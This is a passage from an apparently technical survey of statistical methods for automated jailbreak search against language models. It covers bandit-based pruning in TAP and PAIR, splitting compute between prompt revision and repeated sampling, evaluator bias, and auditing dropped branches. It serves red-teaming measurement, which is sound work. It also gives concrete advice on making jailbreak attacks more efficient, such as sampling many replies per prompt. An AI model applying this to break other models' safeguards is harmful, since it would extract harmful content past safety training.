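Because an arm's gains can't grow from one pull to the next, a straight line through its recent scores gives an upper estimate of where it will end. Mussi and colleagues propose two rules: one uses this estimate plus an exploration bonus, and the other drops arms in phases. They give error bounds for both rules if the budget is large enough, and show that no rule can avoid this condition.

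Attacks that succeed late break the assumption of shrinking gains. In the earlier example, branch B scored 0, 0.2 and 0.9 over three turns, so its gains grew from 0.2 to 0.7. Extending a straight line after turn two would still have ranked B above branch A, which scored 0.3 every turn, because it would have predicted 0.4 for B and 0.3 for A. But it would have predicted 0 for a branch that scored 0, 0 and 0.9, and ranked that branch below A.

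Revisions can also make a branch worse, for example when the attacker drifts off topic. A search can get around this by ranking branches by their best score so far, which never falls. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that their analysis of sequential halving covers this kind of score, because a quantity that never falls and has an upper limit must settle eventually. They guarantee that the rule finds the best of n arms if the budget is larger than

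2⌈log₂ n⌉ · max over i ≥ 2 of i(1 + t_i)

where t_i is the number of pulls after which any arm's score must be within half the gap between arm i and the best arm of its final value. If ten turns are enough for every comparison among 32 branches, the guarantee requires more than 3,520 turns. A tester wouldn't know the ten in advance, though. A branch that scores 1 for nine turns and then 10 looks completely settled until it succeeds.

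### The branches form a tree

Most theory on tree search comes from games, where the value of a move depends on the best replies to it. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) calculates a confidence interval for each leaf and passes the intervals up the tree. Where the searcher chooses the next step, a node's interval runs from the highest lower bound among its children to the highest upper bound. If three prompts in a branch have intervals of 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0 to 0.7, the interval for the branch's best prompt is 0.2 to 0.7.

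The rule then compares the branch at the root that looks best with its strongest challenger. It picks the one with the wider interval, moves down the tree by choosing the child with the highest upper end at each step, and samples the leaf it reaches. It stops when the challenger's upper end is less than a chosen tolerance above the leader's lower end. With probability at least 1 − δ, the branch it returns is within that tolerance of the best.

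This guarantee requires a fixed tree whose leaves give independent and unbiased samples. In jailbreak search, the attacker generates the tree during the search, and a second run would produce different prompts. Even if the tree were fixed, any untested leaf could be the best one, so the rule would have to sample every leaf outside the winning branch. With four equal branches and TAP's full tree of 1,048,576 final candidates, that is 786,432 prompts.

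Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain that theorists usually treat the tree as fixed because analysing a growing one requires strong assumptions about how scores at one node relate to scores further down. They study how to decide whether the root's value reaches a threshold, which is close to asking whether a tree contains a working attack. In a tree where the attacker makes every choice, confirming a working attack takes samples mainly from the best leaf, while ruling one out takes samples from every leaf. At 29 replies per final candidate, TAP's full tree would require about 30 million replies.

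The first proven guarantee for a fixed budget came only in 2026 and covers trees with two levels. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Li, Nguyen and Jun, 2026) adapts successive rejects to games in which an opponent picks the worst leaf of whichever branch the player chooses. In these games, deleting only the worst leaf of a branch makes the branch look better than it is. The paper's rule deletes a whole branch when the estimated gaps of all its remaining leaves are tied for the largest, and otherwise deletes only one leaf. The corresponding error in jailbreak search is to delete a branch's best prompt, which makes the rest of the branch look weak and more likely to be deleted next.

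Exploration bonuses don't fully protect a search either. Coquelin and Munos (2007) point out in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that the bonus in UCT isn't a true confidence bound. It is calculated as if the rewards seen at a node all came from the same distribution, but that distribution changes as the search changes its choices further down the tree.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects and extends a worst case for UCT and similar search rules. At every step, the search can leave for a known reward or continue. With a depth of five, leaving gives 0.8 at the first step, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while continuing to the end gives 1. The path to the best reward looks worse at every step, so the search keeps returning to the early exits. For a depth of 25, one variant of UCT needs at least 2^1024 tries to reach the best reward, while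 checking every path level by level takes about 2^25, or 34 million. The conference version of Coquelin and Munos's paper addresses this with a confidence interval that widens exponentially with the remaining depth, which forces more exploration near the root.

That bound is almost useless for trees as shallow as TAP's, because at a depth of ten it falls to about one try. A simpler step in the same proof gives at least 512 tries at that depth, more than the 340 candidates in a complete TAP search. The example is artificial, but a conversation could have a similar pattern if the turns that lead to a jailbreak score lower than a direct request that gets a partial answer.

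### More scores don't remove a shared bias

All these variants assume that an arm's scores average out to its true value, which is false when the evaluator has a steady bias. Suppose the best branch has a true average of 0.6 and a rival has 0.4, but the evaluator scores the best branch 0.3 too low every time. The best branch's scores then average 0.3, so successive elimination will eventually drop it, however small the algorithm's error limit is.

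If the evaluator's average error on any branch is known to be at most 0.1 in either direction, a safer rule is to drop a branch only when its average score trails the best by more than 0.2, plus an allowance for random error. This rule never drops some poor branches. A branch whose true average is 0.4 below the best could still score only 0.2 below it on average, however many scores the search collects. Estimating the limit on the evaluator's average error requires evidence from outside the search, such as human labels on replies from different branches.

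*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) left out GPT-4o's evaluations because the model often labelled successful attacks as harmless when the replies were inoffensive in style. If some kinds of attack produce such replies more often than others, a bandit guided by its labels would learn to avoid attacks that work.

### Bandits in red teaming pursue a different aim

Ziakas and colleagues trained ten attackers, each for a different style of prompt, and used a bandit rule to choose among them. They measured the rule by its cumulative regret,

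R(T) = T · μ* − E[X₁ + … + X_T]

where μ* is the average success of the best style and X_t is the result of try t. Low regret means that the rule collected almost as many successes as the best style would have. It doesn't mean that the rule reliably found out which style was best or tested the others enough to dismiss them.

Identifying the best style can take far more testing than minimising regret. Suppose one style works on 50% of requests and another on 48%. Using the worse one for 1,000 requests loses about 20 successes, but picking the better one with 95% reliability takes about 3,400 tries of each. Telling them apart is therefore not worthwhile when the aim is to minimise regret over 1,000 requests.

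Against GPT-4o, Red-Bandit with UCB succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one try and 93.3% with ten. Atoxia, an earlier attacker that doesn't use a bandit, did better with one try (48.2%) and worse with ten (82.4%). Red-Bandit's improvement over ten tries isn't clear evidence of learning, because ten independent tries with a 29.8% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time. If UCB started afresh for each request, ten tries would be just enough to test each style once. The rates may also be too high, because success was judged by checking for refusal phrases.

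*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* uses 9,036 training requests to learn rules for choosing among 70 known jailbreaks, aiming for high total success, then measures success on 1,239 other requests. Allowing five different jailbreaks per request instead of one raised the success rate by up to 36 percentage points. This suggests that different jailbreaks work on different requests, so a jailbreak with a poor average may be the only one that works on a particular request. Pruning it would barely affect total success but could completely hide the model's weakness on that request.

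The paper also tests an explore-then-commit rule, which tries all 70 jailbreaks on the first 129 requests and then uses only the one with the most successes. For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers found an ordering of the training requests that led the rule to pick a poor jailbreak, which succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests. Thompson sampling, which keeps adjusting its choices throughout training, reached 67.2% with the same ordering.

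The researchers searched for that ordering, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens. If the training and test requests are similar, a jailbreak with a 5.1% success rate has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of beating one with a 67.2% rate on 129 randomly chosen requests. Shuffling the requests therefore protects against this failure, but a tester who works through a test set sorted by topic could run into it by accident. Shuffling can't help with the rounds of a tree search, because the attacker has to write the early prompts before it can revise them.

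## Dividing compute between new prompts, deeper revision and repeated measurement

A search with compute left can write a new prompt, revise an old one, collect another reply to a prompt it has already tried, or score an existing reply again. The best choice depends on how much compute each option takes and how often a working prompt gets a harmful answer.

Suppose 2% of an attacker's prompts work, in the sense that the target answers them harmfully on 20% of tries, and the other 98% never work. If the search writes N prompts, collects M replies to each and has a perfect evaluator, its chance of finding an attack is

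1 − (1 − 0.02 · (1 − 0.8^M))^N

The table gives this chance for a budget worth 400 replies. (The last column allows fractions of a prompt. With ten replies each, the budget covers eight whole prompts, which gives 13%.)

| Replies per prompt | New prompts are free | A new prompt costs 35 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 66% | 13% |
| 10 | 51% | 15% |
| 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 50 | 15% | 9% |

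If new prompts take no compute to produce, the search should try each one only once, because a prompt that has just failed is a little less likely to work than a fresh one. If producing a prompt takes as much compute as 35 replies, the best number is 11 replies per prompt. After ten failures, the next reply has a 0.044% chance of success, while starting again with a new prompt gains about 0.040% per reply's worth of compute. After an eleventh failure, the chance falls to 0.035%, so the search should switch to a new prompt.

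*Escaping Alignment* reaches a similar rule by fitting a model to real attacks that make random variants of a request. Another reply to the same variant is about as useful as a reply to a new one, up to a limit of roughly two replies for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. If a reply takes less compute than a new variant, an attacker should collect about that many replies per variant, and otherwise only one. Best-of-N makes its variants with a short program, which takes little compute, so it should collect one reply per variant. The limits are rough because they rest on the judgments of an evaluator, Granite Guardian, and people confirmed only 14% of the jailbreaks it reported on one of the targets.

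Repeating a prompt is also useful only if the target's replies vary. In one experimental arm, *Depth, Not Breadth* sent a single fixed prompt per goal 100 times to a target at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The replies differed only because of how the server batched requests, so they were far from 100 independent tries.

### Moving compute from revision to replies

The figure of 35 replies comes from *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which measured the trade-off in five existing attacks: PAIR, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and BEAST (which builds a string of added text by beam search). The paper tested them on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of which had extra defences, using the first 100 goals in HarmBench.

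Beyer and colleagues saved every intermediate prompt and collected many replies to each at temperature 0.7. StrongREJECT scored the replies from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. From the stored replies, they could work out afterwards what any division of compute between revising prompts and sampling replies would have achieved. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The table shows how many 256-token replies take as much compute as one revision step, first as stated in the paper and then as calculated from its compute figures for Llama 3.1 8B.

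| Attack | Stated cost of a step, in replies | Cost implied by the compute figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG-REINFORCE | 392 | 368 |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 421 |
| GCG | 92 | 87 |
| BEAST | 45 | 58 |
| PAIR | 35 | 26 |

The columns should agree for PAIR, since both use the same attacker and target. The discrepancy hardly affects the advice. With a compute figure of 26, the best number of replies per prompt in the opening example is 10 instead of 11.

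Most of these attacks use nearly all their compute on revision and collect one reply at the end. Shifting compute from revision to collecting more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute, or matched the original result with up to 100 times less. Collecting 100 to 200 replies matched the original attacks' harm scores with the least compute. For higher scores, the best number was close to 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so the true optimum may be higher. It made little difference whether they collected all the replies for the final prompt, spread them evenly over the run, or collected them for the last few prompts.

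A tree search would probably gain much less than 37 points. PAIR already collects a reply after each revision (20 in this experiment), and it improved less than the other attacks. TAP also collects a reply for every branch that passes its filter.

More replies also changed which model looked safer. With GCG and one reply, the attack success rate was 25% on Gemma 3 1B and 32% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, it was 73% on Gemma and 65% on Llama. Both gaps between the models are only a little over one standard error if the results are independent, so the reversal could be chance. The rise within each model is far too large to be chance. On a version of Llama 2 with extra safety training, the success rate of GCG-REINFORCE rose from 12% to 54%.

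### Whether revision improves prompts

Beyer and colleagues suspected that attacks like PAIR succeed largely because they collect another reply at every step. They compared the prompt from each step with the first prompt of the same run, using 50 replies to each. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the run went on. AutoDAN and BEAST each produced better prompts on just one of the four models.

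In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, 50 replies to PAIR's prompts succeeded on 36% of goals, while 50 replies to the unaltered requests succeeded on 46%, though the sampling temperatures may have differed. With 1,000 replies, the unaltered requests reached 61% at temperature 0.7 and 71% at temperature 1.0. A 20-step PAIR run takes about as much compute as 510 replies, so a tester of this model might do better to skip PAIR and sample more replies to the unaltered requests. On Gemma 3 1B, however, PAIR's prompts beat the unaltered requests.

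If revisions don't improve a prompt, its descendants are no more promising than fresh attempts, and a deep tree uses more compute than necessary to collect replies. It would then matter little which branches pruning keeps. But the attacker here was Vicuna-13B, an old and fairly weak model. In Morasso and colleagues' reruns of TAP, changing the attacker moved the success rate by 53 points, which suggests that stronger attackers may make much better use of depth.

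### Harm scores come in clusters

The scores in these experiments fell into two or three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant scored about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. The groups did not shift during the attacks. GCG made refusals rarer, but on most models the answers that weren't refusals were no more harmful at the end of a run than at the start.

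A prompt's average score therefore depends mostly on how often the target refuses it, which is hard to estimate from one reply. Suppose prompt A gets a harmful answer on 20% of tries and prompt B never does. With one reply each, they tie 80% of the time because both are refused. The tie rate falls to 33% with five replies each and 11% with ten. The survival model used earlier assumed bell-shaped noise, which never produces such ties.

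A high score is also more informative than a low one. If A and B look equally likely beforehand, one refusal lowers the chance that a prompt is A only from 50% to 44%, whereas one harmful answer shows that it is A, assuming the evaluator is right. A search can therefore reasonably keep a branch after a single partial or harmful answer, but dropping one after a single refusal makes sense only if replacing it takes little compute.

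### Whether the extra successes are real

More replies give the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open whether the additional successes under repeated sampling reveal harmful behaviour that the target usually suppresses, or whether sampling produces more incoherent text that the evaluator wrongly counts as successful.

Beyer and colleagues checked this by having two people grade 400 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The graders confirmed 59% of the flagged replies from the original one-reply attacks. They confirmed 54% from runs in which StrongREJECT had flagged only one of many replies, where a false alarm matters most. Flags from repeated sampling were therefore only slightly less reliable.

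The paper then corrects its success rates, but the correction contains an error. At 59% precision, GCG's one-reply success rate on Gemma should fall from 25% to 15%. The corrected table gives 20%, and its other one-reply entries also imply a precision of about 79%. For 50 replies, the rate falls only from 73% to 70%, because the correction assumes that the evaluator's errors on different replies to the same goal are independent. Under that assumption, a goal with several flagged replies very likely has at least one real success.

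That assumption is generous, because evaluators can make the same mistake repeatedly. If all the flags for a goal were right or wrong together, 54% precision would reduce the 50-reply rate to 39%, still about twice the corrected one-reply rate. The advantage would disappear only if precision fell to between 20% and 27% at 50 replies but stayed the same for single replies. Beyer and colleagues' check shows no sign of a drop that large, although correcting for precision did move Best-of-N from first place to last in an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

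Collecting extra replies to flagged prompts can also expose false alarms. In the earlier example, 2% of prompts work. If the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of failed replies and the search collects one reply per prompt, only 30% of flagged prompts work. The search can then collect ten more replies to each flagged prompt. If at least one of them is flagged, the chance that the prompt works rises to 80%, and if none is, it falls to 4%. A search of 400 prompts would flag about six, so the check adds only about 56 replies. The check helps only when the evaluator's errors are independent from one reply to the next. A person still has to read the flagged replies to catch errors that the evaluator repeats.

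### Risk-compute curves

Attack success rates after a fixed number of tries don't account for differences in compute between tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes plotting risk against compute instead. For each limit on the number of steps, the method calculates the share of attack runs that have succeeded and the average compute per run, counting each run only up to its first success. Joining these points gives a risk-compute curve. Where the curve is flat, continuing the same attack uses more compute without producing new successes.

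The study summarises a curve by its compute to 50% risk, the average compute at which half the runs have succeeded. It covered ten models and three attacks (GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates), with at most ten steps per run and ten random seeds. The table gives some of the HarmBench results in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training.

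| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tülu 3 after its final training stage | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one multiplied the compute GCG needed by 20, but the compute the templates needed by only 2.8. After ten steps, the templates succeeded on 94% of goals against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smaller. Under PAIR, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to jailbreak than the original at low compute but harder at high compute, so a tester with little compute would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from a tester with a lot.

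The absolute figures need caution because the totals don't match the paper's own formula, in which a model's compute is about 2 × parameters × tokens. The evaluator had 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, read 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per call, so each call takes at least 29 TFLOPs. Every run must include at least one evaluator call, yet ten of the totals in the main results are below 29 TFLOPs. Omitting the evaluator wouldn't explain the totals either, because ten replies from the smallest target take about 3 TFLOPs and the paper reports 8.2 for the templates.

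The stated lengths may be in characters instead of tokens. The evaluator's input contained at most 2,500 characters of request and reply plus some instructions, so 1,800 tokens is unlikely. At about 500 tokens, a call would take 8 TFLOPs, which roughly fits the results for the smallest model. But this doesn't explain why GCG's total for the untrained version of Tülu 3 is only 59.3 TFLOPs, when the formula gives well over 100 TFLOPs for a single step.

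The evaluator's share of compute matters most when comparing attacks that use little compute with attacks that use a lot. Against a 7-billion-parameter target, the formula gives a GCG step about 53 times the compute of a template if the evaluator is left out, but only about six times if each evaluator call takes 32 TFLOPs.

The compute used for scoring also affects how many replies to collect. Beyer and colleagues' budget includes revisions and replies but not scoring. By their figures, a reply from Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.8 TFLOPs and a PAIR revision takes 97, as much as about 26 replies. If scoring each reply took another 32 TFLOPs, a revision would take only as much compute as about three scored replies, and the best number of replies per prompt in the opening example would fall to four. Their evaluator may have used less compute than that, so the best number for their set-up is probably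 between four and ten.

### Counting calls instead of operations

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object to measuring total compute in FLOPs because FLOP counts are unavailable for commercial models and the different kinds of call aren't interchangeable. An outside attacker who sends the target many suspicious prompts may hit rate limits or lose their account, while calls to the attacker's own model carry no such risk. They define the budget as the number of calls to the target and report calls to the attacker model separately.

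Counted this way, the better method depends on the budget. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five target calls but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. Deeper revision paid off early, and cheap new variants caught up. The target matters as well:

| Target, 100 calls | TAP | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Two gpt-oss models | 58.0% and 22.5% | 92.0% and 71.0% |

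He et al. used a 7-billion-parameter attacker, which may partly explain TAP's poor results on gpt-oss. Morasso et al. got much better results with TAP on GPT-OSS 120B using stronger attackers. The evaluator in He et al., Llama Guard 4, may also have misclassified some failed Best-of-N attempts as successes over that method's longer runs.

A tester can sometimes forecast the result of a long run from a short one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per try varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a curve for values between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to 100 tries per goal and predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. *Escaping Alignment* reports smaller errors than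 the beta method when its own statistical model forecasts from 100 tries to 10,000. On one Qwen model, its estimate of the share of goals still unsolved was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the beta method. Both forecasts assume independent tries, so neither applies to a tree search, where each prompt depends on which earlier ones survived.

### Another reply or another score

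Rescoring an old reply only provides another measurement, while sampling a new reply to the same prompt also makes another attempt at a jailbreak. Rescoring therefore helps find attacks only if it improves the search's decisions about what to keep and when to stop.

With n replies scored m times each, the average has the variance given earlier, σ_t²/n + σ_e²/(nm), and costs n(c_t + m·c_e), where c_t is the cost of a reply and c_e the cost of a score. Multiplying the two removes n, and the product is smallest when

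m = (σ_e/σ_t) · √(c_t/c_e)

With the earlier example's noise of 2 points from the target and 1 point from the evaluator, scoring each reply twice is worthwhile only if a reply costs more than eight times as much as a score. That could happen when a small classifier scores long conversations in which the target is a large commercial model, or when the provider limits the number of target calls. When a large language model does the scoring, a score often costs more than a reply, and it is best to score each reply once.

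The answer changes when the target runs at temperature 0. If the target always gives the same reply, all the random noise comes from the evaluator, so generating more replies doesn't help. Only rescoring the reply can reduce the noise, and only if the evaluator's scores vary.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested repeated scoring on Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and the multi-turn attack Crescendo. The attacks targeted five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama Guard 3 served as evaluators. With the evaluator at temperature 0, ten scores always gave the same result as one. At the paper's standard setting, where the evaluator's verdicts varied, counting an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful" lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

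Those lost successes weren't necessarily false. If an evaluator recognises a truly harmful reply 95% of the time, independently on each call, the reply has only a 60% chance of passing ten out of ten. A majority vote would be fairer. The experiment also seems to have used only ten goals, so one goal changing its result moves a rate by ten points. (An appendix gives 1,000 prompts, which conflicts with this.)

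In the same study, changing the evaluator's temperature while TAP was running changed the final success rate by at most 8 points. This fits Mehrotra and colleagues' view that scoring replies repeatedly inside TAP would help only marginally. But the evaluator, Llama Guard, gives yes-or-no verdicts, which leave all candidates tied at the score cut, so the experiment tested only how noise affects the stopping rule.

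Mehrotra and colleagues did not report a test of their own. They were probably right about their easier targets, where most searches ended before the score cut removed anything. On hard targets, their settings are close to the case where rescoring helps most, because they kept the target at temperature 0 wherever they could. If the evaluator's noise is 1 point and a promising branch is 1 point better than its rivals, then under the survival model the branch has a 63% chance of passing a cut if it is scored once and a 91% chance if it is scored four times.

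A full TAP search makes up to 1,360 calls, four for each of its 340 candidates if the relevance check is included. Scoring every reply three times would add 680 calls, a moderate increase of 50%. Mehrotra and colleagues worried about the running time, but they note that TAP's other calls within a round can run in parallel, and so can the extra ones.

Rescoring only the candidates near the cutoff would use much less compute. Scoring the ten closest candidates two more times at each of the eight cuts adds 160 calls, an increase of 12%. The other candidates are far enough from the cutoff that another score would seldom change whether they survive.

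## Measuring how many working attacks pruning lost

Whether extra scoring is worth the compute depends on how many working attacks the cuts are losing, and an ordinary search log doesn't contain enough information to measure this. After a score cut in Mehrotra and colleagues' search, the log may still contain the deleted prompt, the target's reply and the score, but not what the attacker would have written next. The log is therefore enough to calculate how often the surviving branches failed, but not how often the dropped ones would have succeeded.

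No published red-teaming study appears to have continued its discarded branches. Jao and Lampinen compared ranked survivors with random ones, but their search also discards dropped conversations permanently. Researchers have done this kind of audit for searches over reasoning steps. *CoT2-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a low "false-prune rate" and attributes a small share of its system's remaining errors to dropping useful branches too early, especially on unusual topics. The three measurements below are proposals for jailbreak search, based on methods from other fields.

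### Why a dropped branch's score misleads

The scores of dropped branches are too low on average, because bad luck is one of the reasons a branch gets dropped. Judging the branches by those scores would therefore underestimate how many were promising.

Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove this for sequential halving, the rule that repeatedly drops the worse half of the arms. If μ is an arm's true average and μ̂ is the average of its recorded scores, then

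E[μ̂ | arm not selected] ≤ μ ≤ E[μ̂ | arm selected]

Over both outcomes together, the expected value of μ̂ is also at most μ.

Suppose a branch's true average is 5 and each score is either 3 or 7, with equal probability. If the first score is 3, the search drops the branch and its recorded average stays at 3. If the first score is 7, the search scores the branch again, and the recorded average ends at 5 or 7, which is 6 on average. The expected recorded average is therefore 4.5, below the true average of 5, because only branches with a high first score get a second score that can correct the first.

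TAP scores each candidate only once, so its scores don't have this bias before the cut, but they do after it. If 40 candidates are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as in the earlier example, the ten survivors' scores will be about 2.7 points too high on average and the other 30 scores about 0.9 points too low. Collecting a new reply to a dropped prompt and scoring it removes this selection effect, but doesn't show what revising the prompt would have produced.

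### Continuing a random sample of dropped branches

The most direct measurement is to continue some of the dropped branches:

1. During the search, save each dropped candidate's history, including the earlier prompts, replies and scores. The attacker needs these to carry on.
2. After the search, pick dropped branches with a random number generator and record the probability π_i with which each branch i could have been picked.
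3. Continue each picked branch under a rule fixed in advance, and have a person check any reported success.
4. Add up 1/π_i over the branches that succeeded.

The total is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of how many dropped branches would have worked. Let y_i be 1 if branch i succeeds when continued and 0 otherwise. A working branch (y_i = 1) adds 1/π_i with probability π_i, so it adds 1 on average. The expected total therefore equals the true number. *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (2021) gives a short proof for candidates drawn from a beam.

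The selection probabilities can differ between branches. A tester might continue 10% of the branches that just missed the cutoff and 2% of the others. One success in each group would then give an estimate of 10 + 50 = 60 lost branches. However, every dropped branch needs some chance of selection, because the sample can't represent branches that could never be selected.

Medical researchers use the same correction. Doctors usually give the definitive test only to people who screen positive, so they rarely learn about the cases that screening missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan had found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy, and five of those had cancer. Weighting the results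 to represent all 500 patients lowers the scan's detection rate to 57%. A tester who follows only the surviving branches will likewise overestimate the share of working attacks that the score cut keeps.

*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical cancer screening in India, followed up a random selection of the women who had screened negative and weighted the results to represent all 2,331 women. It also had to deal with women who refused further examination. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, describe corrections that assume results are missing at random, meaning that recorded information fully explains who got the definitive test. In a jailbreak audit, choosing at random which pruned branches to continue guarantees this, unless some continuations crash or the attacker model refuses to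 go on.

The search itself can also choose at random which candidates to keep. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland et al., 2026) uses this approach to estimate the total probability of the many texts that could produce a given output. Dropping the least likely texts makes the total too low by an unknown amount. The paper's method instead keeps texts at random and weights each one by the inverse of its probability of being kept. Subtracting the pruned total from the average of several such runs gives an estimate of how much probability pruning lost.

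In a deep jailbreak search, the weights would become very large. A branch that survives seven cuts with a one-in-four chance each time has a weight of 4^7 = 16,384, so a single successful attack on it would dominate the estimate. Sampling the dropped branches afterwards avoids this problem.

### What it means if no continued branch succeeds

At TAP's published settings and without a filter, a failed search drops six candidates after round two and 30 after each of rounds three to nine, or 216 in total. Twenty unsolved goals therefore leave 4,320 dropped branches, and continuing 5% of them means running 216 branches further.

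Suppose none of these succeeds. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then zero, but the true number may not be. The zero-success calculation used earlier for repeated replies gives a 95% upper limit on the average chance of success per branch:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/216) ≈ 1.4%

Pruning dropped 216 branches per goal, so given this result it could still have lost an average of up to about three working branches per goal, or about 60 in all. Lowering that limit to one per goal would require about 600 continuations without a success.

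Finding one case instead of none can also change the estimate substantially. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the scan's corrected detection rate would be 100% if the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found no cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 77% if they had found two. In the jailbreak audit, one success would raise the estimate from zero to 20 lost branches, and three would raise it to 60, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 170.

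The formula treats the 216 results as independent, but branches for the same goal probably tend to succeed or fail together. For the 20 goals in the test, random selection still justifies the limit on the total number of lost branches. But the average can hide how the losses are spread across goals. For example, 60 lost branches could be three for each goal, or they could all belong to one goal.

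Clustering by goal matters more for conclusions about other goals. With about 10.8 continuations per goal and a correlation of ρ between results for the same goal, 216 results provide roughly as much information as 216/(1 + 9.8ρ) independent results.

| Correlation within a goal | Equivalent independent results | 95% upper limit per branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 216 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 109 | 2.7% |
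| 0.5 | 37 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

An audit that finds no successes can't estimate the correlation, because all its results are the same. Evidence from another kind of search suggests the correlation could be high. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) split a model's computation into branches and found that, on 35 of 48 tasks, every branch ended with the same reward. Those branches differed only by small changes to the model's internal state, so rewritten jailbreak prompts should vary more. Auditing more goals, with fewer continuations each, would reduce the effect of clustering.

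The tester should also fix the sample size in advance. Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents check a random sample of the unread ones, and call the relevant share "elusion". Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that repeating such a check until it passes biases the result. In their simplest case, a review that stops once it has found half of a ten-document sample has found only about 45% of the relevant documents on average. A jailbreak audit that adds continuations until the upper limit looks acceptable has a similar problem.

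### What "continue" should mean

A branch dropped after round three had seven rounds left, so a fair continuation allows it at most seven more. The attacker, target version and sampling settings should also stay the same. The continuation also needs a limit on how many places the branch and its descendants may occupy. The table compares three rules for this limit across 216 continuations, assuming that none succeeds early. The original 20 searches took up to 6,800 target queries.

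| Rule | Target queries | What a success shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue alone, keeping one candidate per round | About 3,600 | The branch could succeed with a single place |
| Continue alone, keeping up to ten | About 23,300 | The branch could succeed with a whole beam |
| Return to the beam in place of the lowest survivor | At most 35,500 | The search would have found an attack if it had kept the branch |

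The third rule comes closest to undoing a single cut, because the restored branch must still compete with the others and may be pruned at the next cut. Reusing stored revisions and replies for the other nine survivors would reduce the compute this rule needs. The second rule gives a dropped branch far more compute than it would have received had it been kept, so it overstates how many working attacks pruning lost.

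Most testers have enough compute to use the first rule, but it needs two comparisons. One is to continue some surviving branches alone under the same rule. If they succeed no more often than the dropped branches, the scores weren't helping to choose between them. The other is to use the same number of queries on fresh attempts at the same goals, since some dropped branches will succeed only because they got more tries. If fresh attempts do equally well, the search could have replaced the attacks it lost by starting again.

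### Rerunning the same goals at several widths

Another way to measure the loss is to run the same goals at widths of, say, 10, 20 and 40 and see which goals only the wider searches solve. At a branching factor of 4, a failed search takes 340 queries at a width of 10, 644 at 20 and 1,204 at 40.

The runs need matched proposals, or chance differences in the attacker's writing will hide the effect of the cut. The steps are:

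1. Store every revision, reply and score under the history of the branch that produced it.
2. Whenever a search at another width reaches the same branch, reuse the stored material. Setting the same random seed isn't enough, because the searches make their calls in a different order.
3. Run every width to the same depth.
4. For each pair of widths, count the goals that only the wider search solved and those that only the narrower one solved.

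The count should include attacks found only by the narrower search as well as those found only by the wider one, because a wider search can miss attacks that a narrower one finds. An extra candidate kept by the wider search may produce high-scoring children that displace a better branch and then fail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a similar case, in which removing one candidate makes room for another whose descendants displace a third. The pruned search then explores candidates that the original search didn't.

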